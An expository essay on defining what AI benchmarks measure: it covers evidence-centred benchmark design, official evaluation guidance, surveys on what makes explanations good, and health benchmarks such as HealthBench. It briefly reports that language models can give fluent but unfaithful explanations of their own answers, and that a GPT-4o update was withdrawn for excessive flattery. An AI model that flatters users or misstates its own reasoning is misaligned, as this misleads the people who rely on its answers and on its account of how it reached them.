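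Even after the hospital has defined a correct summary, "accuracy" can mean either the share of correct answers on a fixed set of questions or the expected share on all similar questions. According to the trade news site Executive Gov, NIST notes that the two can differ and need different calculations. The hospital needs the second because it cares about future patients. If a product summarises 95 of 100 randomly chosen records correctly, its expected success rate on similar records could plausibly be from about 89 to 98 percent. NIST has tested a statistical method for such estimates on 22 models and three benchmarks, and found that it quantified the uncertainty more efficiently than simpler approaches.

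### Models with no single use

The most serious objection to ECBD is that general-purpose models have no single use to match. People use the same model to write poems, debug code and ask about a rash, and a benchmark's creators cannot foresee every decision that someone will base on its scores. HELM leaves the choice to users. Because not all of its results will matter to everyone, it advises practitioners to first identify the scenarios and metrics relevant to their own use, then prioritize those when reading the results.

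This division of labour makes sense because nobody can validate one benchmark for every hospital, school and bank. A table of separate results is also more useful to these institutions than a single average.

But the objection partly confuses the use of the benchmark with the use of the model. A general-purpose model can take a test with a narrow purpose, just as a person with many talents can take a driving test. Users can also choose only among the definitions that the designers built in. A hospital that picks "accuracy" from a menu of measures for summaries may get ROUGE-2, which does not measure safety. To choose sensibly, the hospital needs to know what each score means and which decisions it can support, and Liu and colleagues found this information missing.

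A developer may want to know whether a new general-purpose model is better overall. This is a legitimate intended use, but it gives little guidance on which capabilities to include or how to weight them. A designer could name several common uses and test whether the scores predict success in each. Evidence that they do would support claims about those uses, but not about everything else people do with the model.

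Users who need more than a list of constructs to choose from can define their own. *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, 2026) describes a process for turning the concerns of people around a system into constructs evaluators can observe. In its example, a rail operator wants AI software to rank applicants for safety-critical jobs. Managers might ask whether the tool saves time or creates more work, which becomes a question about productivity. They might also ask who benefits and who takes on new risks, which becomes a question about fairness.

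The process can also reveal that testing the model alone would not be enough. Busy recruiters may simply accept the applicants at the top of the list, so its order can affect who gets hired even if recruiters have the final say. The operator can find out whether this happens only by watching recruiters use the tool.

Holmes and colleagues illustrate the process but do not test whether it leads to better decisions. Some of the resulting labels, such as "fairness and equity", are still contested and need definitions. Their proposal shows that choosing relevant results can take much more work than HELM's advice suggests, and a small organisation may need help to do it.

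### Cost, checklists and later use

Filling in the ECBD worksheet properly takes a lot of work. Six of its 20 questions are about validity evidence, and answering one of them may take a separate experiment or a panel of experts. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this could discourage people from building benchmarks. The effort is hard to justify for a quick internal check that a developer will run twice and discard, but it makes more sense for a benchmark that regulators or hospitals will rely on, because the harm from a bad definition could far outweigh the effort of finding a better one.

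Designers may also fill in the worksheet without thinking through their answers. For example, "We use accuracy because it is the standard metric" does not justify the choice, and the case studies found similar answers in published papers. Liu and colleagues state on the worksheet that it is not a checklist, but designers in a hurry can still use it as one. A reviewer could ask what evidence would have led the designers to choose a different definition. If they have no answer, they probably never tested the definition in a way that could have shown it was wrong.

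*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review of the field, describes the ECBD framework alongside separate work by Kardanova and colleagues, who adapted evidence-centered design to benchmarks directly. *BenchBrowser* (2026), a paper on finding evidence about benchmarks' validity, also cites ECBD. These citations don't show that ECBD produces better benchmarks. Liu and colleagues themselves proposed studies with benchmark creators and users to find out how well it works.

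*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (November 2026) was developed in a similar order. Physicians defined the construct, divided it into four domains, and then wrote scoring criteria for each item. They linked every criterion that contains a medical claim to the source passage behind it and checked that the evidence applied to the case. Readers can use these links to challenge individual scoring decisions.

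The benchmark also shows why the definition has to cover what the total score measures. Of its 6,411 criteria, 2,950 concern evidence-based decision-making, 1,567 clinical safety, 1,185 clinical reasoning and 709 clinical foundations. The title uses "clinical reasoning" in a broader sense that includes all four domains. If every criterion counted equally, the domain called "clinical reasoning" would make up only 18 percent of the total. A hospital interested mainly in safety would do better to look at the safety criteria separately.

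### Official guidance

Government bodies began to give similar advice in 2026. NIST wrote its January draft on automated benchmarks mainly for technical staff at organisations that develop, deploy or test AI systems. Smith (2026) reports in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* that NIST wants evaluators to specify the construct and the intended use of the measurements. It also wants them to document whether a benchmark directly measures what they are interested in or is only a proxy for it.

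The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of nine countries and the European Union, sets out the steps in the same order as ECBD. Evaluators first determine why they are doing the evaluation, then define the construct, then consider whether the test measures it. The definition should be precise and acknowledge what it leaves out. If the construct has several components, evaluators should measure them separately or make sure they don't distort one another.

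One of the Network's examples is a hiring tool. A company may want the tool either to find every strong candidate (recall) or to shortlist only strong ones (precision). Suppose 20 of 100 applicants are strong. Tool A shortlists 40 people, including 18 of the strong applicants, and tool B shortlists 12, including 11 of the strong applicants.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall: strong applicants who make the shortlist | 90% | 55% |
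| Precision: people on the shortlist who are strong | 45% | 92% |
| Accuracy: applicants the tool sorts correctly | 76% | 90% |

Tool B has the higher accuracy, but a company that is short of good applicants and has time for 40 interviews should choose A.

The Network also warns that deciding to automate scoring can push evaluators towards constructs that a machine can easily score. It recommends checking automated scores against human judgements on a representative sample. For the medical summaries, such a check should soon reveal that ROUGE-2 scores the wrong sentence about penicillin higher than the correct one.

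A later NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), describes a four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own objectives (TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation). Corporate Compliance Insights, a trade publication, advises companies to ask whether the evaluation gave them the information they needed about the system in its intended use, rather than make "passing TEVV" their goal. In November, NIST used another draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), to open a consultation on measuring uplift, which is how much a system improves people's ability to carry out a task.

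The Network's guidance is narrower than ECBD. It covers how to choose and run existing tests but not how to build new ones. It also excludes evaluations of propensities, so a company that wants to know how often its chatbot insults or stereotypes customers will need other guidance.

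## Surveying experts and users about good explanations

Suppose a bank's software recommends refusing a loan and cites the applicant's low income and large debts. The loan officer needs to decide whether to follow the recommendation. A developer might want to know why the model makes mistakes, and an auditor might want to know whether it discriminates. An explanation that helps one of them may not help the others, so a definition of "a good explanation of an AI's output" has to fit what the explanation is used for.

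Explainable AI is the field that tries to make models' outputs understandable to people. According to *Evaluating Explainability* (2025), its researchers have no clear consensus on what makes an explanation good or useful, partly because the answer depends on the context. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked experts and users which qualities of an explanation matter for which purposes. Liu and colleagues cite this survey as an example of empirical support for a definition.

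### Twelve criteria and six contexts

Liao and colleagues searched the literature for properties of good explanations and settled on 12. They left out the results of using an explanation, such as better decisions, because they wanted to describe the explanation itself.

| Criterion | What a good explanation does |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Truthfully reflects how the AI reached its recommendation |
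| Completeness | Covers everything the AI uses, or helps people understand many of its recommendations |
| Stability | Stays consistent for similar cases |
| Compactness | Gives only the necessary information |
| Uncertainty | Shows how confident the AI is |
| Interactivity | Answers follow-up questions |
| Translucence | Admits its own limitations, such as when it does not hold |
| Comprehensibility | Is easy to understand |
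| Actionability | Helps the person decide what to do next |
| Coherence | Agrees with what the person already knows about the subject |
| Novelty | Provides new or surprising information |
| Personalisation | Suits the person's needs and preferences, such as the level of detail |

Some of these criteria conflict. If the loan model has learned to favour people who apply on Tuesdays, a faithful explanation would mention it. That would contradict what the loan officer knows about credit, so the explanation would do badly on coherence. Completeness and compactness also pull in opposite directions. Designers therefore have to set priorities, and Liao and colleagues expected these to vary with what the person is trying to do. They distinguished six contexts:

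- Model improvement: a developer looks for the causes of errors in order to fix them.
- Capability assessment: someone finds out what a system can and cannot do before deciding whether and how to use it.
- Decision support: someone uses a particular recommendation to make a decision.
- Adapting control: a user learns how the system handles data in order to adjust its behaviour.
- Domain learning: someone studies the patterns a model has found to learn about the subject.
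- Model auditing: someone checks whether the model meets standards of fairness, security or privacy.

### How the surveys worked

Liao and colleagues recruited experts by writing to 25 researchers who had published substantially on explainable AI and asking them to pass the invitation on. Thirty-five people took part, 32 researchers and three data scientists. Each was randomly assigned one of five applications: personal investment, loan applications, hiring, medical diagnosis or predicting whether a defendant will reoffend. For each context, the experts read a short description of a task and rated all 12 criteria from 1 ("not important") to 5 ("very important"). Two experts who had no experience developing models skipped the model improvement context.

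The users were crowdworkers who owned financial assets. All received the investment application, and they rated the criteria in every context except model improvement, because few crowdworkers have developed a model. Thirty-seven people finished, but Liao and colleagues excluded five who took less than ten minutes, which was faster than any expert, leaving 32.

Most of these users knew little about explainable AI, so they completed a training task for each criterion. They read the criterion's definition, chose which of two explanations of a film recommendation met it better, and then saw the right answer. They needed at least six correct answers out of 12 to continue. This test was lenient, since someone who guessed every time had about a 61 percent chance of passing. The training may still have taught them the definitions, which they could look up again during the survey.

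### What the participants considered important

Across both groups and the five contexts they shared, faithfulness had the highest average rating (4.31), followed by translucence (4.27) and uncertainty (4.20). Novelty had the lowest (2.93), although users rated compactness slightly lower than novelty. The table gives the combined averages for six of the criteria.

| | Capability assessment | Decision support | Adapting control | Domain learning | Auditing |
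|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.10 | 4.22 | 4.31 | 4.24 | 4.66 |
| Uncertainty | 4.24 | 4.31 | 4.34 | 4.03 | 4.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 4.24 | 4.07 | 3.72 | 4.19 | 3.60 |
| Stability | 4.06 | 3.88 | 4.09 | 4.27 | 3.97 |
| Completeness | 3.45 | 3.34 | 3.76 | 4.04 | 4.28 |
| Novelty | 2.75 | 3.18 | 2.90 | 3.12 | 2.73 |

For auditing, faithfulness ranked well above every other criterion. One expert explained that an auditor who relies on an unfaithful explanation may base a legal assessment on wrong information. For capability assessment, faithfulness ranked fourth, behind comprehensibility, uncertainty and translucence. Another expert thought leaving out some details could help people who are new to a system.

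Liao and colleagues conclude that people will give up some faithfulness for ease of understanding when they are getting to know a system. The ranking is weak evidence for this, because first and fourth place were only 0.14 points apart and the difference was not statistically significant. The faithfulness ratings, 4.66 for auditing and 4.10 for capability assessment, are more persuasive. But someone who rates faithfulness 4 out of 5 still considers it important, and the ratings do not show how much of it anyone would trade for ease of understanding.

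Other changes also make sense. Comprehensibility mattered less for adapting control, and one expert pointed out that a user changing settings has time to think. Only the experts rated model improvement, and they rated faithfulness (4.61) and stability (4.27) highest, while interactivity dropped to 3.33. The low rating for novelty in domain learning is harder to explain, since people presumably study a model's patterns to learn something new. Perhaps the participants associated "surprising" with "unreliable".

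Experts and users disagreed most about personalisation. Users rated it 4.28 for capability assessment and 4.09 for adapting control, while experts rated it 3.63 and 2.94. For decision support, experts rated interactivity higher than users did (4.29 against 3.81). Liao and colleagues suggest that experts imagine people questioning the system until they understand it, whereas users prefer to get a suitable explanation straight away.

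### How far the statistics support this

Liao and colleagues' central claim is that the importance of the criteria depends on the context. For the experts, they report this interaction between criterion and context as F(55, 2106) = 3.351 with p = 0.038. F compares the variation an effect explains with the variation expected by chance, and p is the probability of an F at least that large if there were no effect. The two numbers do not match, because an F of 3.351 with these degrees of freedom would give a p-value far below 0.001, while a p-value of 0.038 corresponds to an F of about 1.37. The paper also prints 3.351 as the F for the main effect of context, so someone may have copied it into the wrong place. If the p-value is correct, the evidence that experts' priorities vary with the context is only moderate.

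The combined averages contain smaller errors. For translucence in adapting control, the paper gives 4.46, which is higher than both the experts' average of 4.29 and the users' average of 4.44. The domain learning column has 11 numbers for 12 criteria, so the values above for uncertainty and completeness come from recombining the two groups' averages.

Liao and colleagues pooled the groups because they found no significant difference in how experts and users adjusted their priorities to the context (p = 0.529). But with 67 people, the study could easily have missed a real difference. The groups' general priorities did differ significantly (p = 0.002), so pooling can obscure a disagreement that a designer needs to know about. For example, the pooled average of 3.94 for personalisation in capability assessment describes neither group well.

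The same problem affects the comparison of applications. Liao and colleagues found no significant effect of the application on the experts' ratings, and used this to justify studying only investment with the users. A judge deciding on bail may well need different explanations from someone choosing shares, but with only about seven experts per application, the study was unlikely to detect the difference unless it was large.

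### Turning ratings into a score

Liao and colleagues propose using the ratings as weights. If researchers can score an explanation method on every criterion, they can calculate a weighted average for each context and warn people against using the method where its score is low:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\sum_c w_c\, s_c}{\sum_c w_c}$$

Here $s_c$ is the method's score on criterion $c$, and $w_c$ is that criterion's importance in the context. Suppose method A justifies a recommendation by showing similar past cases, which people find easy to understand, while method B lists all the factors in the model's calculation. The scores below are invented, and the weights are the combined ratings from the surveys.

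| Criterion | Method A | Method B | Weight for decision support | Weight for auditing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Completeness | 0.3 | 0.8 | 3.34 | 4.28 |
| Uncertainty | 0.8 | 0.4 | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Comprehensibility | 0.9 | 0.4 | 4.07 | 3.60 |

For decision support, A scores 0.67 and B scores 0.62. For auditing, B leads by 0.643 to 0.637. The order changes with the context, as it should, but B's lead in auditing is so small that lowering its comprehensibility score from 0.40 to 0.36 would put A ahead. With the users' ratings alone, the two methods almost tie for auditing.

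The lead is small because all the ratings are high. Participants rated each criterion separately, so they could call as many important as they liked, and nine of the 12 averaged above 3.5 overall. Weights this similar give nearly the same result as a plain average. The scale also shrinks the lead, because a criterion that everyone rates "not important" still has a weight of 1. Subtracting 1 from every rating widens B's lead for auditing from 0.007 to 0.017. A better survey might ask participants to divide 100 points among the criteria, so that giving more points to one would leave fewer for the others.

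A weighted average also lets a method's strength on one criterion make up for its weakness on another. An auditor may not want this, because an explanation that misrepresents the model is unacceptable even if it is easy to read. The auditor could instead require a minimum faithfulness score, such as 0.8, and reject A immediately. *Evaluating Explainability* sets no minimums but lets users add one for each criterion.

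Researchers cannot yet fill in all the scores. Liao and colleagues knew of no established way to measure how well an explanation communicates uncertainty, although participants considered this one of the most important criteria in several contexts.

### Asking people and testing them

The participants in these surveys gave opinions about explanations without using any to make a decision. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, distinguish three levels of evaluation that involve actual explanations:

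- In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task. Doctors might diagnose patients with the help of a model's explanations, and the researchers would count the errors they catch.
- In human-grounded evaluation, people do a simplified task. They might choose the better of two explanations or use an explanation to predict the model's output.
- In functionally grounded evaluation, nobody takes part. Researchers calculate a stand-in for quality, such as how few factors an explanation mentions.

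Trials with real users and tasks provide the most direct evidence but cost the most. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that cheaper tests are useful only if researchers know which of them predict success in which real tasks. The surveys, which Doshi-Velez later worked on with Liao, address part of this problem. For example, if auditors mainly need faithfulness, a cheap test for auditing should measure it.

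A test that is easy to run can also give the wrong answer. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, showed people 24 pictures of meals, along with explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. The explanations either showed four similar meals or listed the main ingredients the AI had recognised. The AI was right about 75 percent of the time.

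Two experiments with an AI that assessed the fat content of meals found opposite preferences in a simplified task and a realistic one. In the simplified task, a common human-grounded test, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide, and 62 percent preferred the AI that showed similar meals. In the realistic task, participants judged the fat content themselves with the AI's help. Of the 65 who saw explanations, 63 percent preferred the AI that listed ingredients, and 65 percent trusted it more.

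Participants' preferences in the real task were no better a guide to their performance. When the AI was wrong, participants answered correctly 63 percent of the time if they had seen similar meals, but only 48 percent if they had seen the list of ingredients. They preferred the ingredient lists, even though these left them more likely to accept the AI's mistakes. Explanations of either kind raised overall accuracy from 68 to 74 percent, which was no better than the AI alone.

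Buçinca and colleagues think mental effort explains the reversal. People must study the explanation to predict the AI's decision, so they prefer the easier kind, but when making their own decision they can skip a demanding explanation and accept the recommendation. In a follow-up, 11 people did the real task while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the similar meals. Talking may have made them pay closer attention to the explanations.

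The AI was simulated and the subject was food, so the percentages may not carry over to doctors or loan officers. But both experiments produced the same main results when repeated, and those results are a good reason not to treat satisfaction as a measure of quality.

They count less directly against the surveys by Liao and colleagues, because knowing which qualities matter is different from recognising them in a particular explanation. A patient may be right to want an accurate diagnosis even if she can't tell whether she has received one. Users may likewise be right that faithfulness matters most, even if they often prefer an unfaithful explanation when they see one.

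The importance ratings can still be wrong where people misjudge their own behaviour. Users rated the importance of compactness at only 2.84 for decision support, perhaps because they imagined themselves reading everything carefully. If Buçinca and colleagues are right about mental effort, many would ignore a long explanation when making a decision. Testing this would require a trial in which people can skip the explanation.

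### What the list leaves out

Participants could rate only the 12 criteria that Liao and colleagues had taken from the literature. Timo Speith, a philosopher who studies explainable AI, found nearly 250 proposed properties in 160 publications, so any short list depends on many choices about what to include. He presented this count at a 2025 seminar where 20 experts used the 12 criteria as a starting point for designing experiments. In the seminar's report, *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly list trust, reliance, mental effort and the joint performance of person and AI among the missing criteria, and consider the 12 too technical.

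Part of this criticism concerns the results of using an explanation, such as trust and joint performance, which Liao and colleagues deliberately set aside. But the seminar's distinction between perceived and actual understanding does reveal a gap. People could find an explanation "easy to understand" and still misunderstand it. A loan officer might read "income contributed 40 percent" as a statement about the applicant's chances of repaying, when it describes the weight of income in the calculation.

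For auditing, the seminar prioritized actual understanding, faithfulness, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, and the auditor's trust in the system. This largely agrees with the surveys, but the experts started from the same list, so they were not an independent check. Trust is an odd choice, because a good explanation of a discriminatory model should make the auditor trust that model less.

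Interviews can reveal criteria that researchers would not think of. *Writing Better Software Explanations* (2026) collected properties of explanations from 11 publications and from interviews with software users, then asked about them in a survey. The users wanted explanations to be clear, brief and relevant, which the 12 criteria roughly cover. They also wanted politeness, and no emojis or advertising. A company could score well on all 12 criteria and still annoy its customers by putting advertisements in its explanations, so these preferences matter even though they may seem trivial next to faithfulness.

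A later survey of German-speaking users, *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found that respondents disagreed about how important it is for a recommender system to adapt its explanations to the context. The median rating was 4, or fairly important, but some respondents gave it a 1, meaning not important at all. Explaining the criteria behind a result had a higher median of 5.

Researchers also don't necessarily measure what people say they want. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Donoso-Guzmán, Sirka Kacafírková and colleagues, 2025) sorted 82 user studies into the six contexts. Fifty concerned decision support, 24 capability assessment, nine domain learning, three model improvement, one auditing and none adapting control. Twenty-nine of the studies measured trust, but only one measured whether the explanation correctly reflected the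 model's reasoning, the measure closest to the surveys' top criterion.

This gap is smaller than it looks, because researchers usually test faithfulness by computation and the review covered only studies with users. It would be more worrying if the same systems had never been tested technically. The review also provides a comparison for the size of Liao and colleagues' surveys. The healthcare studies averaged 34.5 participants, and about half of the purely quantitative ones had 16 or fewer.

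### Language models' explanations of their own answers

Liao and colleagues had in mind systems that predict a risk or recommend an option, usually with a separate method to explain the result. A language model can write its own explanation. A chatbot can also answer follow-up questions and adjust the level of detail, so it meets the criteria of interactivity and personalisation with little extra work. Its explanations also tend to be fluent, but faithfulness is difficult because a model can write a convincing reason that had nothing to do with its answer.

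Researchers often call an explanation plausible if people find it understandable, coherent and convincing. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) describes language models' self-explanations as highly plausible but questionably faithful, because developers train the models to give coherent and helpful answers. The paper also criticises the usual measure of plausibility, similarity to a human-written explanation. If a person rejects a loan application because of debts and the model cites unstable income, both reasons may be sound, but the model's explanation scores badly because it differs from the person's. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) concludes that plausibility and measured faithfulness need not improve together, so evaluators should test both.

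People's ratings can even favour false explanations. In *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026), human raters preferred a type of explanation whose claims about the user's tastes and the recommender's workings could not have been correct, though the differences between the best-rated types were small. Raters also gave higher marks to explanations that were longer (a correlation of 0.458) or harder to read, although shorter, more readable ones would do better on compactness and comprehensibility.

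Users can also treat a thinking model's written reasoning as an explanation. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared DeepSeek-R1's reasoning with summaries of it, explanations written afterwards, and correct reasoning steps generated by a program. A different group of people rated each type. People rated R1's own reasoning lowest for comprehensibility, predictability and faithfulness, and the program's steps highest.

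Readers' ratings are good evidence of comprehensibility, because readers know whether they could follow a text. They are not good evidence of faithfulness, because readers cannot see how the model reached its answer and can judge only whether the text looks like an honest account. In *Do explanations generalize across large reasoning models?* (2026), users likewise gave higher ratings to reasoning that led other models to consistent answers, and their ratings followed consistency more closely than accuracy. This pattern is tentative, because the comparison included only four combinations of models.

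A better test of faithfulness is whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. If a model's explanation for rejecting an applicant is her debts, removing the debts should usually change its answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applied this test with other language models making the predictions. Self-explanations raised the accuracy of the predictions by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and for the best models they corrected about a third of the wrong predictions.

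Self-explanations therefore contain information about how models behave, but most of the wrong predictions remained wrong. The test is also a version of the prediction task that misled Buçinca and colleagues' participants. A developer who wants to anticipate a model's behaviour has good reason to use the test, but it doesn't show that the explanation would help a loan officer decide.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people answered questions with a language model's help. When the model was right and cited no sources, an explanation made participants more likely to agree with it, and 78.2 percent did. When the model was wrong, an explanation made them less accurate, and 17.2 percent of their answers were correct. Explanations also made participants more confident, whether the model was right or wrong, and less likely to ask a follow-up question. In Liao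 and colleagues' surveys, the top criterion for decision support was communicating the AI's uncertainty, and these explanations had nearly the opposite effect.

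## Other ways to find out what users need

A man with diabetes feels sick and tells a chatbot that he may have food poisoning. He wants to hear that it is nothing serious. He skims the first few lines of the reply and closes the window. The chatbot would have helped him more by asking about his insulin, because vomiting after a missed dose can be a sign of diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. And if the chatbot sends everyone with an upset stomach to hospital, people who have never used it will wait longer in the emergency department.

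A definition of good medical advice could start from what users say they want, what they do, what benefits them, or how the model affects other people. Liao and colleagues' survey about explanations covered only what people say they want. Researchers have also interviewed the people who evaluate models, studied records of use, asked experts to write criteria, and run trials with users.

### Interviews with people who evaluate models

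For *Deconstructing NLG Evaluation* (2022), Zhou, Daumé and colleagues interviewed 18 people who build or study software that generates text, and surveyed 61. When asked which qualities mattered most, 77 percent of those surveyed included correctness, 49 percent usability, 47 percent coherence and 44 percent fluency.

The interviewees did not always mean the same things by these words. One had learned from linguists that fluency and grammaticality are distinct, but thought that most people in the field didn't know this. The distinction matters to speakers of African American English, in which "she been married" is a natural way to say that someone has been married for a long time. A benchmark that equates fluency with standard American grammar would give that sentence a lower score. Another interviewee answered a question about quality by naming a metric, perplexity, which measures how poorly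 a model predicts a text. HELM's definition of accuracy also confused a quality with the metrics used to measure it.

Many of these evaluations were done without a particular user in mind. About a quarter of the survey participants had no plans to deploy their system, and 77 percent evaluated systems partly to report the results in a paper. One interviewee usually tried not to think about users at all.

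Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who evaluate products built on language models. Representational harms occur when a system demeans a social group, ignores it or portrays it less favourably than others, for example by stereotyping. All 12 had rejected public datasets, benchmarks or tools because these did not suit their product well enough. One, for example, needed to test workplace situations, which differ from ordinary chats. Seven could not use some tests because the designers had not clearly defined what the tests measured. One interviewee said that evaluators still have to decide what benchmark score indicates a problem.

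These answers support making a definition explicit and specific to a product and setting, and giving its users guidance on how to read the scores. But the interviews do not show which portrayals harm people, because the participants spoke as evaluators and not as members of the groups portrayed. The needs of evaluators and of those groups can conflict. Several interviewees gave low priority to measuring harms they did not know how to reduce, since their time was limited. That makes sense for an engineer, but a definition based only on engineers' needs could leave out the harms that are hardest to fix.

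Neither study shows how common these problems are. Harvey and colleagues sent cold emails to 73 practitioners and got one interview, so they found the other interviewees through contacts, social media and referrals. People who had struggled with public tests may have been more willing to talk. Zhou and colleagues' percentages predate ChatGPT.

### Records of use

In *How People Use ChatGPT*, Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025) studied the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. They used software to classify a representative sample of conversations, so that no researcher had to read the messages. The share of messages unrelated to work grew from 53 percent to more than 70 percent. Practical guidance, information and writing accounted for nearly 80 percent of conversations, and programming for relatively few. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* divides the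 messages differently. In 49 percent, users asked for information or advice, in 40 percent they asked the model to carry out a task, and in 11 percent they did neither, as when they reflected on their lives.

Benchmarks emphasise different tasks from the ones users need help with. In *Evaluating LLM Metrics Through Real-World Capabilities*, Miller and Tang (2025) identified six common uses from a survey of Danish workers: summarising, technical help, reviewing work, structuring data, generating text and finding information. They checked the list against the 100 most common occupational tasks in over four million prompts to Claude. Those tasks made up about half of that use. Developers regularly reported results on about 20 benchmarks, including GSM8K, but Miller and Tang found suitable ones for only four of the six uses. They sorted the tasks themselves and made up the example prompts, so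 the comparison depends partly on their judgement. But *LLM Benchmark-User Need Misalignment for Climate Change* (2026) reports a similar gap in climate benchmarks, which concentrate on science and looking up facts, while users more often want practical knowledge and structured explanations.

Usage records can also make a vague capability such as "writing" more precise. According to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT*, about two-thirds of writing requests are for changes to text the user has supplied. A benchmark that only has models write new essays would not test whether they can improve someone's letter without changing its meaning.

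The most common tasks are not necessarily the most important. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) report in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* that more than 5 percent of ChatGPT messages are about health. Suppose the share is exactly 5 percent, and a model handles 70 percent of these messages well and 98 percent of all others. Weighted by frequency, its score is 96.6 percent, which does not show that the model handles 30 percent of health messages poorly.

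The records also depend on the product. OpenAI's *Signals individual data*, which continues the ChatGPT study with messages up to September 2026, excludes company accounts and the coding tool Codex. OpenAI warns that it therefore probably underrepresents business and technical use. On Claude, by contrast, computer and mathematical tasks made up 35 percent of conversations in February 2026, according to *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026) describes a steady decline in work messages on consumer ChatGPT between July 2024 and December 2025, but people may have moved to their employers' accounts rather than used it less for work.

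Broad categories can hide what particular users need. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, paid 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their ChatGPT histories, which contained 202,590 conversations. They applied OpenAI's categories, then used software to group similar conversations without preset categories. The second analysis showed that translation between Urdu and English was the largest topic in Pakistan (7.2 percent) and that self-reflection was among the top five in Brazil (5.5 percent). OpenAI's "practical guidance" category does not separate questions about symptoms from questions about religious practice, though the two may need very different answers.

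For each country, one of the researchers also read 100 conversations in which people mainly expressed themselves, and nearly all of them also contained a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length before asking whether the age gap was acceptable there. Separate benchmarks for emotional support and factual advice could miss such conversations, because a good answer has to provide both. The participants were online gig workers and two-thirds were men, so the percentages don't describe whole countries, though the examples show needs that a global average can hide.

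Usage records reflect what people can already do with a model. After a major update to ChatGPT's image tool in April 2026, the share of messages involving images and other media rose to 7.8 percent worldwide, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Records from the month before would have underestimated the demand. Usage records contain even less evidence of demand from someone who gave up on ChatGPT because it wrote poor Yoruba.

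The records also don't show whether an answer helped. A long conversation may mean that the user was interested or that the model kept misunderstanding. Clicks and ratings, which some of Zhou and colleagues' interviewees relied on, may mislead because users may reward flattery. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made GPT-4o excessively flattering, and explained that it had relied too much on short-term feedback. A student might likewise give high ratings to a tutor that praises every essay, and use it more often, without learning to write better. Records of use are therefore better evidence for which tasks to include in a definition than for what counts as doing them well.

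### Criteria written by experts

When there is no standard for judging replies, experts can write one. HealthBench, which OpenAI published in 2025, contains 5,000 health conversations and criteria that doctors wrote for judging the replies. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) reports that 262 doctors from 60 countries took part. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for content that a reply should avoid. The benchmark uses a language model, GPT-4.1, to check which criteria a reply meets. The score is the total for those criteria divided by the highest possible total.

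An invented example for the man with diabetes shows how this works:

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advises urgent care if his breathing is unusual | 8 | No | Yes |
| Asks whether he has diabetes | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests small sips of fluid | 2 | Yes | No |
| Suggests that he sleep it off first | −6 | No | Yes |
| **Score** | | **7/15 = 0.47** | **7/15 = 0.47** |

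A and B have equal scores, even though A omits a vital warning and B includes dangerous advice. As with the weighted scores for explanations, a health service that considers some advice unacceptable would have to check for it separately.

Doctors also disagree about whether replies meet the criteria. Borgohain and Mariathas analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 doctors, usually two per case, and found disagreement in 22.5 percent of cases. The doctors considered the criterion met in 77 percent of their judgements. Two people answering at random, but saying "met" 77 percent of the time, would disagree in about 35 percent of cases, so the doctors' kappa is slightly under 0.4.

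*Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) used the HealthBench criteria to test Google's AI search summaries. GPT-4.1's automatic scoring agreed with doctors slightly more closely than the doctors agreed with one another (0.707 against 0.681, where 1 is perfect agreement). This is a reason to trust GPT-4.1's scoring about as much as another doctor's, but doctors often disagree with one another.

Only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts came from some doctors being generally stricter than others. Missing context or ambiguous wording multiplied the odds of disagreement by 2.55, while genuine medical uncertainty had no measurable effect (an odds ratio of 1.01). Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that filling in the gaps could reduce disagreement, although these problems explained only about 3 percent of the variation. Filling in the gaps would also make the test less realistic, because patients often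 leave out important facts and a good adviser has to ask for them. *AcuityBench* (2026), which tests how urgently models think patients need care, separates cases on which doctors agree from ambiguous ones and checks whether the model's answers to the ambiguous cases reflect the doctors' uncertainty.

Experts can write the tasks in addition to the criteria. For *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work in 44 occupations. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. For 220 of the tasks, other professionals compared the models' work with a human expert's without being told which was which. Claude Opus 4.1, the best of the models tested in 2025, did at least as well as the expert in 47.6 percent of comparisons. Newer models may do much better.

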